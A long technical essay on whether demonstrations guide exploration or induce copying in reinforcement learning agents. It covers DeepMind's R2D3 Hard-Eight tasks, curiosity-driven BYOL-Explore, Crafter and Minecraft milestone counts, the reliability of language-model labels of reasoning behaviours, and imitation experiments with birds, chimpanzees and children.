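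The cloned agent does seem to have performed parts of other tasks. In Remember Sensor, the way to the blocks crosses sensors that give a small penalty. R2D3, DQfD and the cloned agent all received some negative rewards, which DeepMind takes to mean that all three walked down the hallway. The cloned agent and DQfD also occasionally earned a reward in Drawbridge and Navigate Cubes, but too rarely to show up in the learning curves. So an agent trained purely to copy can also perform a demonstrated sub-behaviour before it succeeds at the task.

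The differences between individual agents are weak evidence against close copying. In Push Blocks, R2D2 agents explored in much the same way regardless of random seed or training time. R2D3 agents varied a lot, both from one another and over time, although they all had the same 100 recordings. Agents that followed the recordings closely should have looked more alike. The evidence is weak because clones can also diverge once they leave the situations in the recordings.

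DeepMind's finding that a small demo ratio worked best is a little more useful. If R2D3 had succeeded by faithfully reproducing the demonstrations, more training on them should have helped, but it generally didn't. However, a value-based agent can retrace a demonstration exactly even if it rarely trains on it.

The better reasons for ruling out imitation are that R2D3's objective has no term for matching the expert and that its agents went beyond the demonstrations once they began receiving reward. They handled the bat more efficiently than the human demonstrators, and one exploited a bug that nobody had shown them. Seeing only the raised bat at 0.5 billion steps would not have been enough to distinguish R2D3 from an agent trained by behaviour cloning.

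The remaining claim is that trying the demonstrated actions led to the reward. An agent could hardly have solved Baseball any other way, since the ball is out of reach and only the bat can get it down. But the early sub-behaviours were far from sufficient. Two Baseball agents had the bat and still couldn't hit the ball after 4 billion steps. In Push Blocks, the demonstrations narrowed the search, but about 15 billion steps still passed between DeepMind's first snapshot and the start of rapid learning, enough for more than 20 million episodes of the length the humans needed.

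The result may also depend on when these tasks give reward. In the block-stacking experiments of Nair and colleagues, the agent without a cloning loss stopped early to avoid losing the reward it already had. An R2D3 agent holding a bat has received no reward yet, so it has none to lose by continuing. In tasks that reward each stage, the same kind of guidance could leave an agent stuck at a safe intermediate point.

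Guided exploration is still the best explanation of how R2D3 learned. The early behaviour shows that the demonstrations changed what the agents tried. Imitation is an unlikely reason for this change, given the training objective and the agents' later departures from the recordings.

### The same tasks without demonstrations

In *BYOL-Explore*, Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that did well on five of the eight Hard-Eight tasks without demonstrations. The agent explored by curiosity, meaning that it earned extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. For about three years before this result, it was possible to think that the tasks were out of reach without an expert.

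The agent contains a network that predicts what it will observe up to ten steps ahead, given the actions it takes. The network predicts a compressed version of each observation, not the raw image. The agent then maximises

$$r_t = r_{e,t} + \lambda\, r_{i,t}, \qquad r_{i,t}=\max\!\left(\frac{\ell_t}{\sigma}-\mu,\;0\right)$$

where r_e is the task's reward (after rescaling), ℓ_t is the total error of the predictions made about the new observation, σ is a running estimate of how much these errors vary, and μ is a running average of the rescaled errors. Only observations that were harder to predict than average earn a bonus. The weight λ is 0.01. As the network learns to predict one part of the room, the bonus there fades and the agent has a reason to try something else. A ball falling off a plinth would be hard to predict the first few times.

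| Task | Average human | With curiosity | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 7.90 | 9.94 | 0.01 |
| Drawbridge | 12.30 | 11.38 | 0.00 |
| Navigate Cubes | 7.80 | 10.00 | 3.95 |
| Wall Sensor | 9.10 | 10.00 | 0.02 |
| Throw Across | 5.70 | 8.46 | 0.00 |
| Wall Sensor Stack | 8.60 | 3.32 | 0.01 |
| Push Blocks | 8.40 | 1.86 | 0.30 |
| Remember Sensor | 7.60 | 0.00 | −0.29 |

These are the highest scores reached at any point in training, averaged over three runs, so they somewhat overstate the agents' performance. The 3.32 on Wall Sensor Stack is about what the average would be if one of the three runs succeeded.

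The curious agent beat the human average on four tasks, including Throw Across, which R2D3 had solved only with extra demonstrations. It was a single agent trained on all eight tasks at once, whereas DeepMind had trained a separate R2D3 agent for each.

Two older curiosity methods, which measure surprise differently, scored almost nothing on Baseball. But one of them reached the maximum score on Navigate Cubes. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the method encourages an agent to move through space, which that task requires. The other tasks mostly require the agent to handle objects.

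The comparison with R2D3 is not controlled. Besides adding the curiosity reward, Guo and colleagues used a different, on-policy learning algorithm and a different set of actions, and gave the agent a written instruction for each task. These differences seem to matter. Trained on the task's reward alone, their agent averaged 3.95 on Navigate Cubes, where R2D2 had never earned any reward. It also finished below zero on Remember Sensor without having seen a demonstration, so penalties on that task are weaker evidence that an agent has learned the route from an expert.

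BYOL-Explore overturns the idea that these tasks need demonstrations. R2D2's complete failure reflected the limits of R2D2 and its way of exploring. An agent can discover for itself that a bat will bring down a ball, so its use of a demonstrated tool doesn't prove that the demonstrations were responsible. To show that they were, researchers need to compare the agent with one that explores in the same way but has no demonstrations. DeepMind made this comparison between R2D3 and R2D2, so the later result doesn't undermine it.

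If anything, the result makes guided exploration slightly more plausible. An agent with a completely different aid to exploration solved most of the same tasks, which suggests that finding the reward was the main obstacle and that demonstrations could have helped by making it easier to find. The support is limited because the prediction task also trains the part of the network that interprets images, so better perception may account for some of the gain. Guo and colleagues did not have the computing power to separate the two effects on these tasks.

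Demonstrations still helped more than curiosity when the agent had to meet an exact condition. R2D3 learned Push Blocks, and it learned to stack blocks against the sensor once DeepMind had fixed the bug, while the curious agent did poorly on both tasks. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports that a later curiosity method scored above human level on six of the eight tasks, including Push Blocks for the first time.

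Guo and colleagues scored their agents by reward and did not count milestones, so it is unclear whether curiosity led the agents to pick up the bat as early as demonstrations did, or whether the agents spent longer on things unrelated to the apple.

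## Measuring which sub-behaviours an agent performs over training

DeepMind's evidence from Baseball is how many agents picked up the bat and how early they did so. These measurements depend on what the researchers decide to count and how many episodes they watch.

### Saving, replaying and counting

Researchers save copies of the policy at intervals during training. They run each copy for many episodes without updating it, detect the events they have defined, and plot how often each event occurs against the amount of training.

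Events are easy to detect in a simulator, which tracks the position of every object, but researchers still have to define them. "Raises the bat" could mean that the bat is above a certain height for one frame or for a whole second, and the one-frame definition will also count accidental bumps. Researchers also have to decide how much random action to allow during measurement. R2D3's noisiest actors may fail to complete a sequence that a greedy copy of the same network would complete. Researchers can use the greedy copy to measure what the agent has learned, or the noisy actors to measure what it tries during training.

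With 200 episodes per agent, as in DeepMind's Baseball analysis, an event that occurs in half of them has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Running more episodes reduces that margin but not the differences between seeds, so each seed needs its own curve. At 4 billion steps, three of DeepMind's five Baseball agents got the apple almost every time and two were stuck, so an average success rate of about 60% would not describe any of them.

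### Finding where an agent gets stuck

When milestones have to happen in order, the most useful number is often the conditional rate, the share of episodes reaching one milestone that go on to reach the next. Here are some invented results for one agent in a task like Baseball:

| Milestone | Episodes out of 200 | Share of all episodes | Share of those that reached the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
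| Picks up the bat | 160 | 80% | 80% |
| Raises the bat | 120 | 60% | 75% |
| Knocks the ball down | 6 | 3% | 5% |
| Touches the ball to the sensor | 3 | 1.5% | 50% |
| Collects the apple | 3 | 1.5% | 100% |

The conditional rates show that knocking the ball down is the only bottleneck, although the last three milestones look about equally hard when judged by their share of all episodes. The success rate is the product of the last column, 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5%. Learning to use the sensor perfectly would only double the success rate to 3%, while learning to knock the ball down half the time would raise it to 15%.

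Conditional rates get less reliable further down the table because fewer episodes reach the later steps. The 50% for the sensor comes from three successes in six episodes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 88%. The six episodes may also have been unusually easy, for example because the ball landed next to the sensor. If the simulator allows it, researchers can start the agent with the ball already on the floor and measure the later steps directly.

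### Places and distances

When behaviour doesn't divide neatly into milestones, researchers can map the places an agent visits, as DeepMind did for Push Blocks. Such a map is easy to make and needs no definition of success, but it is hard to interpret when objects move between episodes, because the same spot may hold a block in one episode and nothing in the next. Plotting the agent's position relative to the nearest block would avoid this problem.

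The total distance that objects move is more closely related to the task, and it reflects partial progress that a yes-or-no milestone would miss. But the total is the same for an agent that pushes one block ten metres into a corner and one that pushes ten blocks a metre each towards the sensor.

### What 200 episodes without reward can show

DeepMind's R2D3 agents earned no reward in their 200 Baseball test episodes at 0.5 billion steps. If an agent succeeds with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no success in 200 is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

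$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

so 200 failures in a row give a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the agent's success rate. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of episodes.) Together, the five agents' 1,000 episodes bound their average rate at about 0.3%, though one of them could still be as high as 1.5%.

Even within those bounds, an agent could collect many rewards during training. An agent that succeeds once in 10,000 episodes has a 98% chance of no successes in 200 episodes, but it would collect about 100 rewards over a million training episodes. Half a billion steps come to about a million episodes at the average length of the human demonstrations, although an agent that keeps failing probably plays longer, and therefore fewer, episodes. A hundred successes could matter a great deal to R2D3, because its learner replays surprising fragments more often than others.

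Longer testing helps only up to a point. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a success, and those episodes test only the saved policy, not the earlier versions or noisier actors that also filled the replay buffer.

*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* reports the absence of reward only for the test episodes, so the agents' early bat-raising came before regular success, and perhaps before any success. Each actor receives every reward before sending it to the buffer, so logging a running count of positive rewards per actor, with the step at which the first one arrived, would show when the agent first succeeded. The replay buffer alone is not enough, because new experience eventually overwrites the old. If the log also recorded milestones, researchers could measure how often the agent raised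 the bat before its first reward.

### Twenty-two achievements in Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a benchmark built around a fixed list of 22 milestones, called achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond. Crafter resembles a simplified, two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights monsters in a new world every episode.

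Hafner measures success rates in Crafter during training, with no separate test. The rate for each achievement is the share of all episodes in the first million steps in which the agent unlocked it at least once, with ten seeds per method. This catches rare early successes that a test of a saved policy would miss, but it doesn't show when the successes happened. For example, an agent that never unlocks an achievement in the first half of its episodes and unlocks it in 40% of the second half gets the same 20% rate as an agent that unlocks it in 20% of episodes throughout.

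The table gives some of these rates for random play, three learning methods and human experts. Rainbow is an improved form of Q-learning, PPO adjusts its policy directly, and DreamerV2 learns a model of the world and plans with it.

| Achievement | Random | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up after sleeping | 93.6% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 92.8% | 73% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 74.9% | 83.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
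| Place a table | 4.4% | 52.3% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 4.8% | 21.1% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 78% |

An agent's success rates should be compared with a random player's. DreamerV2 wakes up safely in 93% of episodes, but random key presses do slightly better. Its 86% success rate for placing a table is evidence of learning, because random play achieves only 4%.

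Each achievement from collecting wood to making a stone pickaxe requires the one before it, so we can find where an agent gets stuck by measuring how often it completes each step after reaching the previous one. DreamerV2 collected stone in about 72% of the episodes in which it had a wooden pickaxe, but made a stone pickaxe in only about 0.5% of those in which it had stone. A stone pickaxe requires having wood, stone and a nearby table at the same time, and DreamerV2 may have moved away from its table or used up its wood. PPO got stuck earlier. It made a wooden pickaxe in about a third of the episodes in which it placed a table, and collected stone in only one in seven of the episodes in which it had a wooden pickaxe.

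Hafner also combines the 22 rates into a score S by averaging their logarithms,

$$\ln(1+S)=\frac{\ln(1+s_1)+\ln(1+s_2)+\dots+\ln(1+s_{22})}{22}$$

where s_i is the rate of achievement i in percent. The logarithm favours breadth. Going from 0% to 1% on a hard achievement adds 13 times as much to the sum as going from 90% to 95% on an easy one. Human experts score 50.5, DreamerV2 10.0 and random play 1.6. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of tools for building agents in the game, still uses the same achievements and score. But a single score can hide what an agent does. Rainbow and PPO are almost level at 4.3 and 4.6, although Rainbow defeated a zombie in 40% of episodes against PPO's 2%, and PPO made a wooden pickaxe four times as often.

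Unlike DeepMind's milestones, Crafter's achievements each earn one point of reward the first time they occur in an episode, so one would expect high rates from any agent that learns from reward. Hafner's second benchmark is the better comparison for behaviour without reward, because its agents receive none and explore out of curiosity. One of them placed a table in 16.7% of episodes and drank water in 52.1%, compared with 4.4% and 9.3% for random play. Like the curious agent in Baseball, it had no demonstrations.

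### Counting items in Minecraft

OpenAI counted sub-behaviours on a much larger scale in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), which trained a model to play Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers first trained a separate model on 1,962 hours of recorded play to infer each key press from the frames before and after it. They then used the inferred key presses for ordinary behavioural cloning.

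Video PreTraining (VPT) plots the average number of each item that saved copies of the cloned model collected over 2,500 hour-long episodes. The model learned to chop down trees, turn logs into planks and make crafting tables, though it averaged only 0.19 tables an hour against 5.44 for experienced human players. These averages don't show how often the model made at least one table, since 0.19 could mean one table in 19% of episodes or nineteen tables in 1% of them.

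The clone did all this without any reward, so early milestones alone can't rule out pure copying.

Milestone curves can also miss what an agent has learned. The clone's item counts levelled off about a third of the way through training. But when Baker and colleagues briefly trained copies from different points on recordings of people building houses, the later copies did better. The clone had evidently kept learning something that didn't yet show in its play.

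The researchers then trained the model on reward, with the aim of getting a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The agent earned reward for each item along the usual route, from logs to the pickaxe itself. Most runs also included a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, measured by KL divergence. The items each agent obtained show how far it got:

| Starting point | Penalty for leaving the cloned policy | Progress |
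|---|---|---|
| Random network | No cloned policy to leave | Sometimes sticks, never logs reliably |
| Clone of all the videos | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Clone trained further on early-game videos | Yes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Clone trained further on early-game videos | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes. Baker and colleagues think the agent forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while it was learning from reward to chop trees and make planks. The item counts fit this explanation, since the agent kept the early skills and never reached the later ones. The penalty keeps pushing the agent to copy, and here it preserved skills until the agent got far enough to be rewarded for them.

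Conditional rates show more clearly than overall rates where the agent falls behind people. The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people with the same goal. Both found diamonds in about a quarter of the episodes in which they had the required iron pickaxe. But when they found diamonds, people went on to make a diamond pickaxe about 80% of the time, while the agent did so only about 13% of the time. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, so the agent may often have found only one or two, or run out of time.

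### Letting software find the sub-behaviours

People who knew the task chose all of these milestones. Neuroscientists who study mice have a way to identify behaviours without choosing them in advance. Their software, MoSeq (short for "motion sequencing"), treats behaviour as a series of short, repeated movements called syllables, and assumes that the animal's pose changes according to one rule within each syllable. Without being given definitions of movements such as turns, it searches for the rules and the division of the recording into syllables that together best account for the movement. The original version relied on depth cameras. *Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to body points, such as the nose and paws, that other software tracks in ordinary video.

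People still make some of the decisions. *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice* adjusted kappa, a setting that controls how long syllables tend to last, until the typical syllable lasted ten frames, or about 0.4 seconds. This produced 32 common syllables. The researchers watched 24 clips of each and named it before analysing the results, so that the results could not influence the names. "Dart forward" suited 20 of its 24 clips and "turn left" suited 17, but in 8 of those 17 the turn was related to the mouse coming down from its hind legs.

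Once the syllables have names, comparing their frequencies over time works like comparing milestones over training. *Unbiased quantification of persistent postural and motor deficits following spinal cord injury* reports that several kinds of forward acceleration became rarer in mice one day after an injury and remained so one to six weeks later. One grooming syllable was significantly rarer only in the later period.

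It is less clear how much the syllables depend on the software. *vmTracking enables highly accurate multi-animal pose tracking in crowded environments* found that two tracking methods of different accuracy led to nearly identical syllables, but compared them on only one video. For *Machine learning reveals prominent spontaneous behavioral changes and treatment efficacy*, researchers ran Keypoint-MoSeq and another program, VAME, on the same videos, but had to set kappa by hand to get syllables of comparable length. Agreement between the programs on how long a movement lasts would therefore mean little.

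The same approach could suit simulated agents, whose exact positions the simulator already records. It might reveal a repeated movement that nobody thought to define, such as pressing a block against a sensor in an odd way. But a 0.4-second syllable is closer in scale to "turn left" than to "fetch the bat", so analysts would have to find longer sequences of syllables and work out what each sequence achieves.

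### Asking a language model to label reasoning

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, its sub-behaviours include checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. No simulator can detect these, so researchers usually ask another language model to read the solution and label them.

In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 first to split each solution into steps and then to sort each step into one of eight types. The steps, joined together, had to reproduce the original text exactly. After reinforcement learning, the share of steps that only repeated earlier results fell from 21.4% to 14.2%, while verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1% and backtracking from 5.6% to 6.4%. Part of these rises comes from the fall in repetition, because the shares must add up to 100%. If the repetitive steps are excluded, verification still rises from 6.7% to 9.4%,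 but backtracking hardly changes, from 7.1% to 7.5%. Pardinas and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

Raw counts have a different problem because longer solutions contain more of every behaviour. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted four reasoning behaviours during training. They also found that 20 training steps with a method that learns only from wrong answers increased changes of approach nearly 15-fold and reflection more than sixfold. The solutions became much longer, so the extra text may account for part of the increase.

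The labels are more reliable for some behaviours than for others. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro count four behaviours in 80 solutions, 50 of which a small model had produced during reinforcement learning. They compared its counts with a human's and with GPT-5.2's using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters' counts match perfectly.

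| Behaviour | Agreement with the human | Agreement with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying an answer | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Backtracking | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Working backwards from the goal | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Setting subgoals | 0.56 | 0.81 |

A curve for verification or backtracking is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a curve for subgoals is much less so. The two models agreed with each other on subgoals far more closely than Gemini agreed with the human. Checking one model's labels against another's can overstate their accuracy, because both models may misread the same passages.

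With only one human rater, we can't tell whether Gemini was bad at spotting subgoals or whether people would disagree about them too. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, had two people label the same responses. For the outcome of a disputed claim, the labelling model agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other (0.52 against 0.54), so most of the difficulty there seems to come from the category itself.

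Those two figures are values of Cohen's kappa (no relation to the MoSeq setting), which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two labellers each mark a behaviour as present in 98% of solutions. They would agree 96.1% of the time even if they labelled at random, so 97% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.23. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three people agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, with a kappa of 0.14. The paper reasonably attributes the low kappa to how rarely the labels varied, so it doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. But the high agreement doesn't show that the labellers can tell when a step is missing.

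Broad labels are easier to agree on. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the model and the human labellers reached a kappa of 0.94 when judging only whether a whole solution mainly tried to solve the problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. Judging which of two solutions shows more of a given strategy is of intermediate difficulty. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), models making this comparison matched human judgement 83% of the time for backtracking and 75% for planning.

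Curves over training also require checking the labeller at several points in training, because the model's writing changes as it learns and a labeller that works well on late solutions may misread early ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a sensible design that uses ten solutions from each of ten points in training. The labelling model and the human annotators agreed on 89.3% of the 664 items they judged (a kappa of 0.76), and they agreed 80.7% of the time on which step an item belonged to. Reporting agreement separately for each point would show whether it changes over training.

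Drift matters most for rare behaviours. Suppose 1% of steps work backwards from the goal, and the labeller correctly labels 90% of these but mislabels 2% of all other steps. The measured rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the marked steps will be mistakes. If training then changes the model's style so that the labeller mislabels 3% of other steps, the measured rate rises to 3.9%, although the model's reasoning hasn't changed.

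### When the milestones come from the expert

The most serious bias in milestone counts comes from basing the milestones on the expert's route. The counts then measure how closely an agent resembles the expert, so an agent that solves the task another way will seem to be failing. In Wall Sensor Stack, the R2D3 agent that used the sensor bug would have scored zero on "stacks the blocks" even though it collected the apple.

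OpenAI's Minecraft experiments contain a milder case. Players normally make sticks from planks, which they make from logs. The agent that started from a random network sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves instead. This would have shown up in a calculation of how often planks led to sticks, but not in a table that assumed the usual order.

This bias matters when comparing agents trained with and without demonstrations. If every milestone comes from the demonstrations, agents that saw them may reach more milestones without being better at the task. The bias is probably small in Baseball because the agent can't reach the ball without the bat. In a task with several good solutions, a curiosity-driven agent could make as much progress as one guided by demonstrations and still reach few or none of the milestones.

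It helps to define milestones by results, such as "the door is open", rather than by methods, such as "the blocks are stacked". Researchers can also count the successful episodes that skipped a supposedly necessary milestone. Even one shows that the list of milestones is wrong, and a large number means the agent has found another route.

Even a list that doesn't come from demonstrations will leave some behaviours out. Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps in Crafter and saw it dig tunnels, build bridges across lakes and close itself into caves at night to keep zombies out. Crafter's list of 22 achievements includes placing a stone, but doesn't distinguish placing one to build a bridge from placing one to close off a cave.

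## Tests that tell guided exploration from copying

Milestone counts can show that an agent picks up the bat early in training, but a clone might pick it up just as early. To find out why an agent does something, researchers have to change the demonstration, the reward or the surroundings and see whether the behaviour changes. Psychologists have run experiments like this on animals and children since the 1960s, partly because an animal has no training objective to read.

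### Birds, apes and children

A two-action test uses a problem with two equally good solutions. Half the observers see one solution and half see the other. If each group favours the solution it saw, the demonstration must have taught it more than where to look, since both groups watched a demonstrator handle the same object for the same food. But the observers might have learned how the object moves rather than what the demonstrator did. *True Imitative Learning in Pigeons* avoids this problem by using a treadle that goes down and delivers food whether a pigeon presses it with its beak or its foot.

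In *Testing for imitative and nonimitative social learning in the budgerigar*, Heyes and Saggerson used a box with a blue stopper and a black one. A bird could remove either stopper by pulling it up or pushing it down. Each observer watched another bird remove one stopper, then got food for removing either stopper in either direction. The observers removed both stoppers in the direction they had seen, so they had learned more than a fact about one object.

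The two-action test is weak at telling guidance from copying because both actions earn the same reward. A learner that cares only about food has no reason to abandon a solution it has just seen succeed. The test can show that a demonstration influenced the observer, but not that the observer would still follow it if the other action were better.

A "ghost" display shows an object moving without a demonstrator. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* describes a keeper raising a hammer on clear fishing line and dropping it onto a nut. An observer that learns from this can't be copying anyone's body movements. Children do well with such displays, and *The Ghosts in the Computer* reports learning in children as young as 17 months. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* reviews an experiment in which a door on a box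 moved by itself. Two-year-olds then moved the door in the same direction, while great apes opened it but did not match the direction. The University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees and children* summarises a study of 40 chimpanzees and 40 children, which found that chimpanzees can learn from physical results in simple situations but rely more on watching other chimpanzees in complex ones.

Failing to learn from a ghost display doesn't prove that an animal needs someone to copy, because removing the demonstrator also removes the company and perhaps the reason to pay attention. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, therefore kept a person in the scene. Their chimpanzees had to spit water into a tube until a peanut floated within reach. Some saw a full demonstration. Others saw a person pour water into the tube from a bottle, which showed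 the result but not the action they needed. The experiment gave evidence of emulation, in which the observer works towards the result by its own means.

Puzzle-box demonstrations that include useless steps come closest to separating guidance from copying. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of a box and poked a rod into the hole underneath, where it only hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull out a reward. One box was opaque and the other was clear, so observers could see the rod hit the barrier only in the clear one. Each observer tried both. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into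 the useless hole.

| Observers | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees largely dropped the useless step once they could see that it did nothing, and those that started with the clear box mostly skipped it with the opaque one too. The percentages are rough because each group had only six animals. But in separate tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could touch the food over one that couldn't, and usually avoided a rake behind a barrier, so they probably understood why the top hole was useless.

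The box also allowed a two-action test, because its front door could be opened by lifting or sliding. Chimpanzees that had seen the door lifted then lifted it a median of 96% of the time, against 33% for those that had seen it slid. The same animals therefore kept the demonstrated way of opening the door but dropped the poking of the top hole. This is what we would expect if the demonstration guided their exploration, since both ways of opening the door work, while poking the top hole wastes effort.

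The children copied the useless step even when they could see it did nothing. Horner and Whiten had the experimenter leave the room during each attempt, because children in a pilot study had thought the game was about copying. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found the same "over-imitation" in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, so a wish to please the experimenter can't fully explain it. The children may have assumed that an adult who repeats a step has a reason for it. *What's Special about Human Imitation* describes 14-month-olds who watched an adult switch on a light with her forehead. They used their foreheads too if her hands had been free, but used their hands if hers had been under a blanket.

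As with the opaque box, copying a useless step is sensible for an artificial agent that can't tell which steps matter. A similar test can therefore distinguish guided exploration from copying only if the agent has some way to find out which steps matter.

### The same tests for trained agents

Most of these designs can be adapted to trained agents, and researchers can add others that would be impossible with a chimpanzee, such as training a clone on exactly the same experience.

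| Test | If the agent copies | If demonstrations guide it | Did R2D3 undergo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the demonstrations during training | It stops improving | It keeps improving, if it already earns reward | No |
| Train a clone on the same recordings | Both perform the same sub-behaviours throughout | They may start alike, then diverge | Partly: scores, but no milestone counts for the clone |
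| Change the starting layout | It often fails | It adapts, if it has trained on enough variety | Yes, in every episode |
| Add a useless or costly step | It keeps the step | It drops the step once the cost is noticeable | No |
| Offer a better route | It stays on the expert's route | It switches after finding the better one | By accident, through the sensor bug |
| Withdraw a live expert midway | It stops, or repeats what it saw even when that fails | It carries on if that works, and otherwise tries something else | No, it had only recordings |
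| Measure similarity to the demonstrations | Similarity stays high | Similarity falls where reward favours something else | No |

Removing the demonstrations is a simple test, but the result can be ambiguous. In *Exploring demonstration pre-training with improved Deep Q-learning*, Pettersson, Westphal and Riveiro trained agents on human play and then left them to learn from their own games. Compared with agents that had never seen a human play, these agents did better at a car-racing game and worse at Space Invaders, where they shot targets in a distinctive pattern that seemed to fade with further training. The fading could mean that reward was guiding the agents, since an agent guided by reward should lose a habit that earns nothing. It could also be forgetting, because neural networks lose useful habits too when their training data changes, as OpenAI's Minecraft agent apparently did. Researchers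 could check whether the score fell as the pattern faded, which would suggest forgetting.

The opposite test is to remove the agent's own experience. In *Informational Trade-offs of Learning from Expert Demonstration*, Gelpi, Tang and Cunningham trained Q-learning agents to find food and avoid a wolf on a small grid, with an expert playing 0%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training games. The agents with 25% survived longest, and every mixture did better than 0% or 100%. Agents that learned only from the expert's games became good at avoiding the wolf but didn't reliably eat. They learned from reward like all the others, so this narrowness came from never having tried anything themselves, not from copying.

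A clone trained on the same recordings is the most useful control for early sub-behaviours. The comparison can mislead if the clone is weak for an unrelated reason, such as too few recordings. The comparison is more convincing if researchers also change the reward and continue training, since only the guided agent can respond to the new reward.

Useless steps make a clearer test if they carry an explicit penalty. At R2D3's discount factor, ten wasted steps reduce the value of a later reward by only 3%, which might be too little to change the agent's behavior. The agent should also be able to skip a useless step with a single different action that immediately returns it to a familiar situation. If avoiding the step takes many lucky choices in a row, the agent may keep it only because it never finds the alternative.

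Repeating the test with different penalties could roughly measure how strongly the agent copies. In the earlier toy example, an agent with an imitation term of strength λ = 0.05 followed the expert half the time when the penalty for doing so was 0.1. It would follow the expert a quarter of the time at a penalty of 0.2 and a tenth of the time at 0.5. Without the imitation term, it should stop following the expert at any penalty it can detect. Noisy choices could also make the agent follow the expert gradually less often as the penalty rises, so the test needs a comparison agent that chooses between the same two options but has no demonstrations.

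Testing whether an agent will switch to a better route than the expert's can be even harder, because an agent guided by reward may never find that route. Researchers can get around this by starting some episodes partway along it. If the agent has collected the larger reward there many times and still returns to the expert's route, copying becomes a much better explanation.

Similarity scores are easy to compute and easy to misread. For their experiment with coloured gems, Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared a participant's path p with a simulated agent's path j using

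$$s(p,j)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}d\big(p_t,j_t\big)\right)$$

where d is the distance between the two positions at time t. Identical paths score 1. A path that runs parallel to the agent's, one square away, scores 0.37. But a person who walks along exactly the same straight line three squares behind the agent scores only 0.05, so the formula can rate a late copy as less similar than a different route. Taylor-Davies and colleagues used the score only to decide which of two agents a participant had followed, which reduces the problem. For a trained agent, the equivalent would be to compare it with demonstrations it saw and equally good ones it didn't see.

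### Experts who share the agent's world and then leave

An expert can also be another agent in the same environment. The learner can see it but has no access to its actions or rewards. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid world with three identical-looking goal tiles and a hidden correct order that changed between episodes. An agent earned 1 point for the first tile it reached and for each correct tile after that, and lost 1.5 points for a wrong one. Agents that trained alone learned to visit one tile and stop. Agents that trained with ordinary reinforcement learning alongside experts did the same, because seeing an expert succeed didn't change their own reward.

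Ndousse and colleagues then also trained the network to predict what the agent would see next, which it could do well only by representing what the experts were doing. Most of the agents trained this way outscored their experts. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed once the order was clear. No expert had demonstrated waiting, and nothing in the objective favoured acting like the experts, so the agents must have learned from reward when to follow.

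These agents would still have failed a simple withdrawal test. In one training run that Ndousse and colleagues examined closely, the agent could at first solve the task alone, but after about 500,000 episodes it had come to depend on the experts and avoided exploring without them. It had learned that exploring alone reduced its reward, though its behavior resembled that of a copier with nobody to copy. When the researchers made 75% of the training episodes solo, the agent kept its ability to work alone and did better than agents that had always trained alone.

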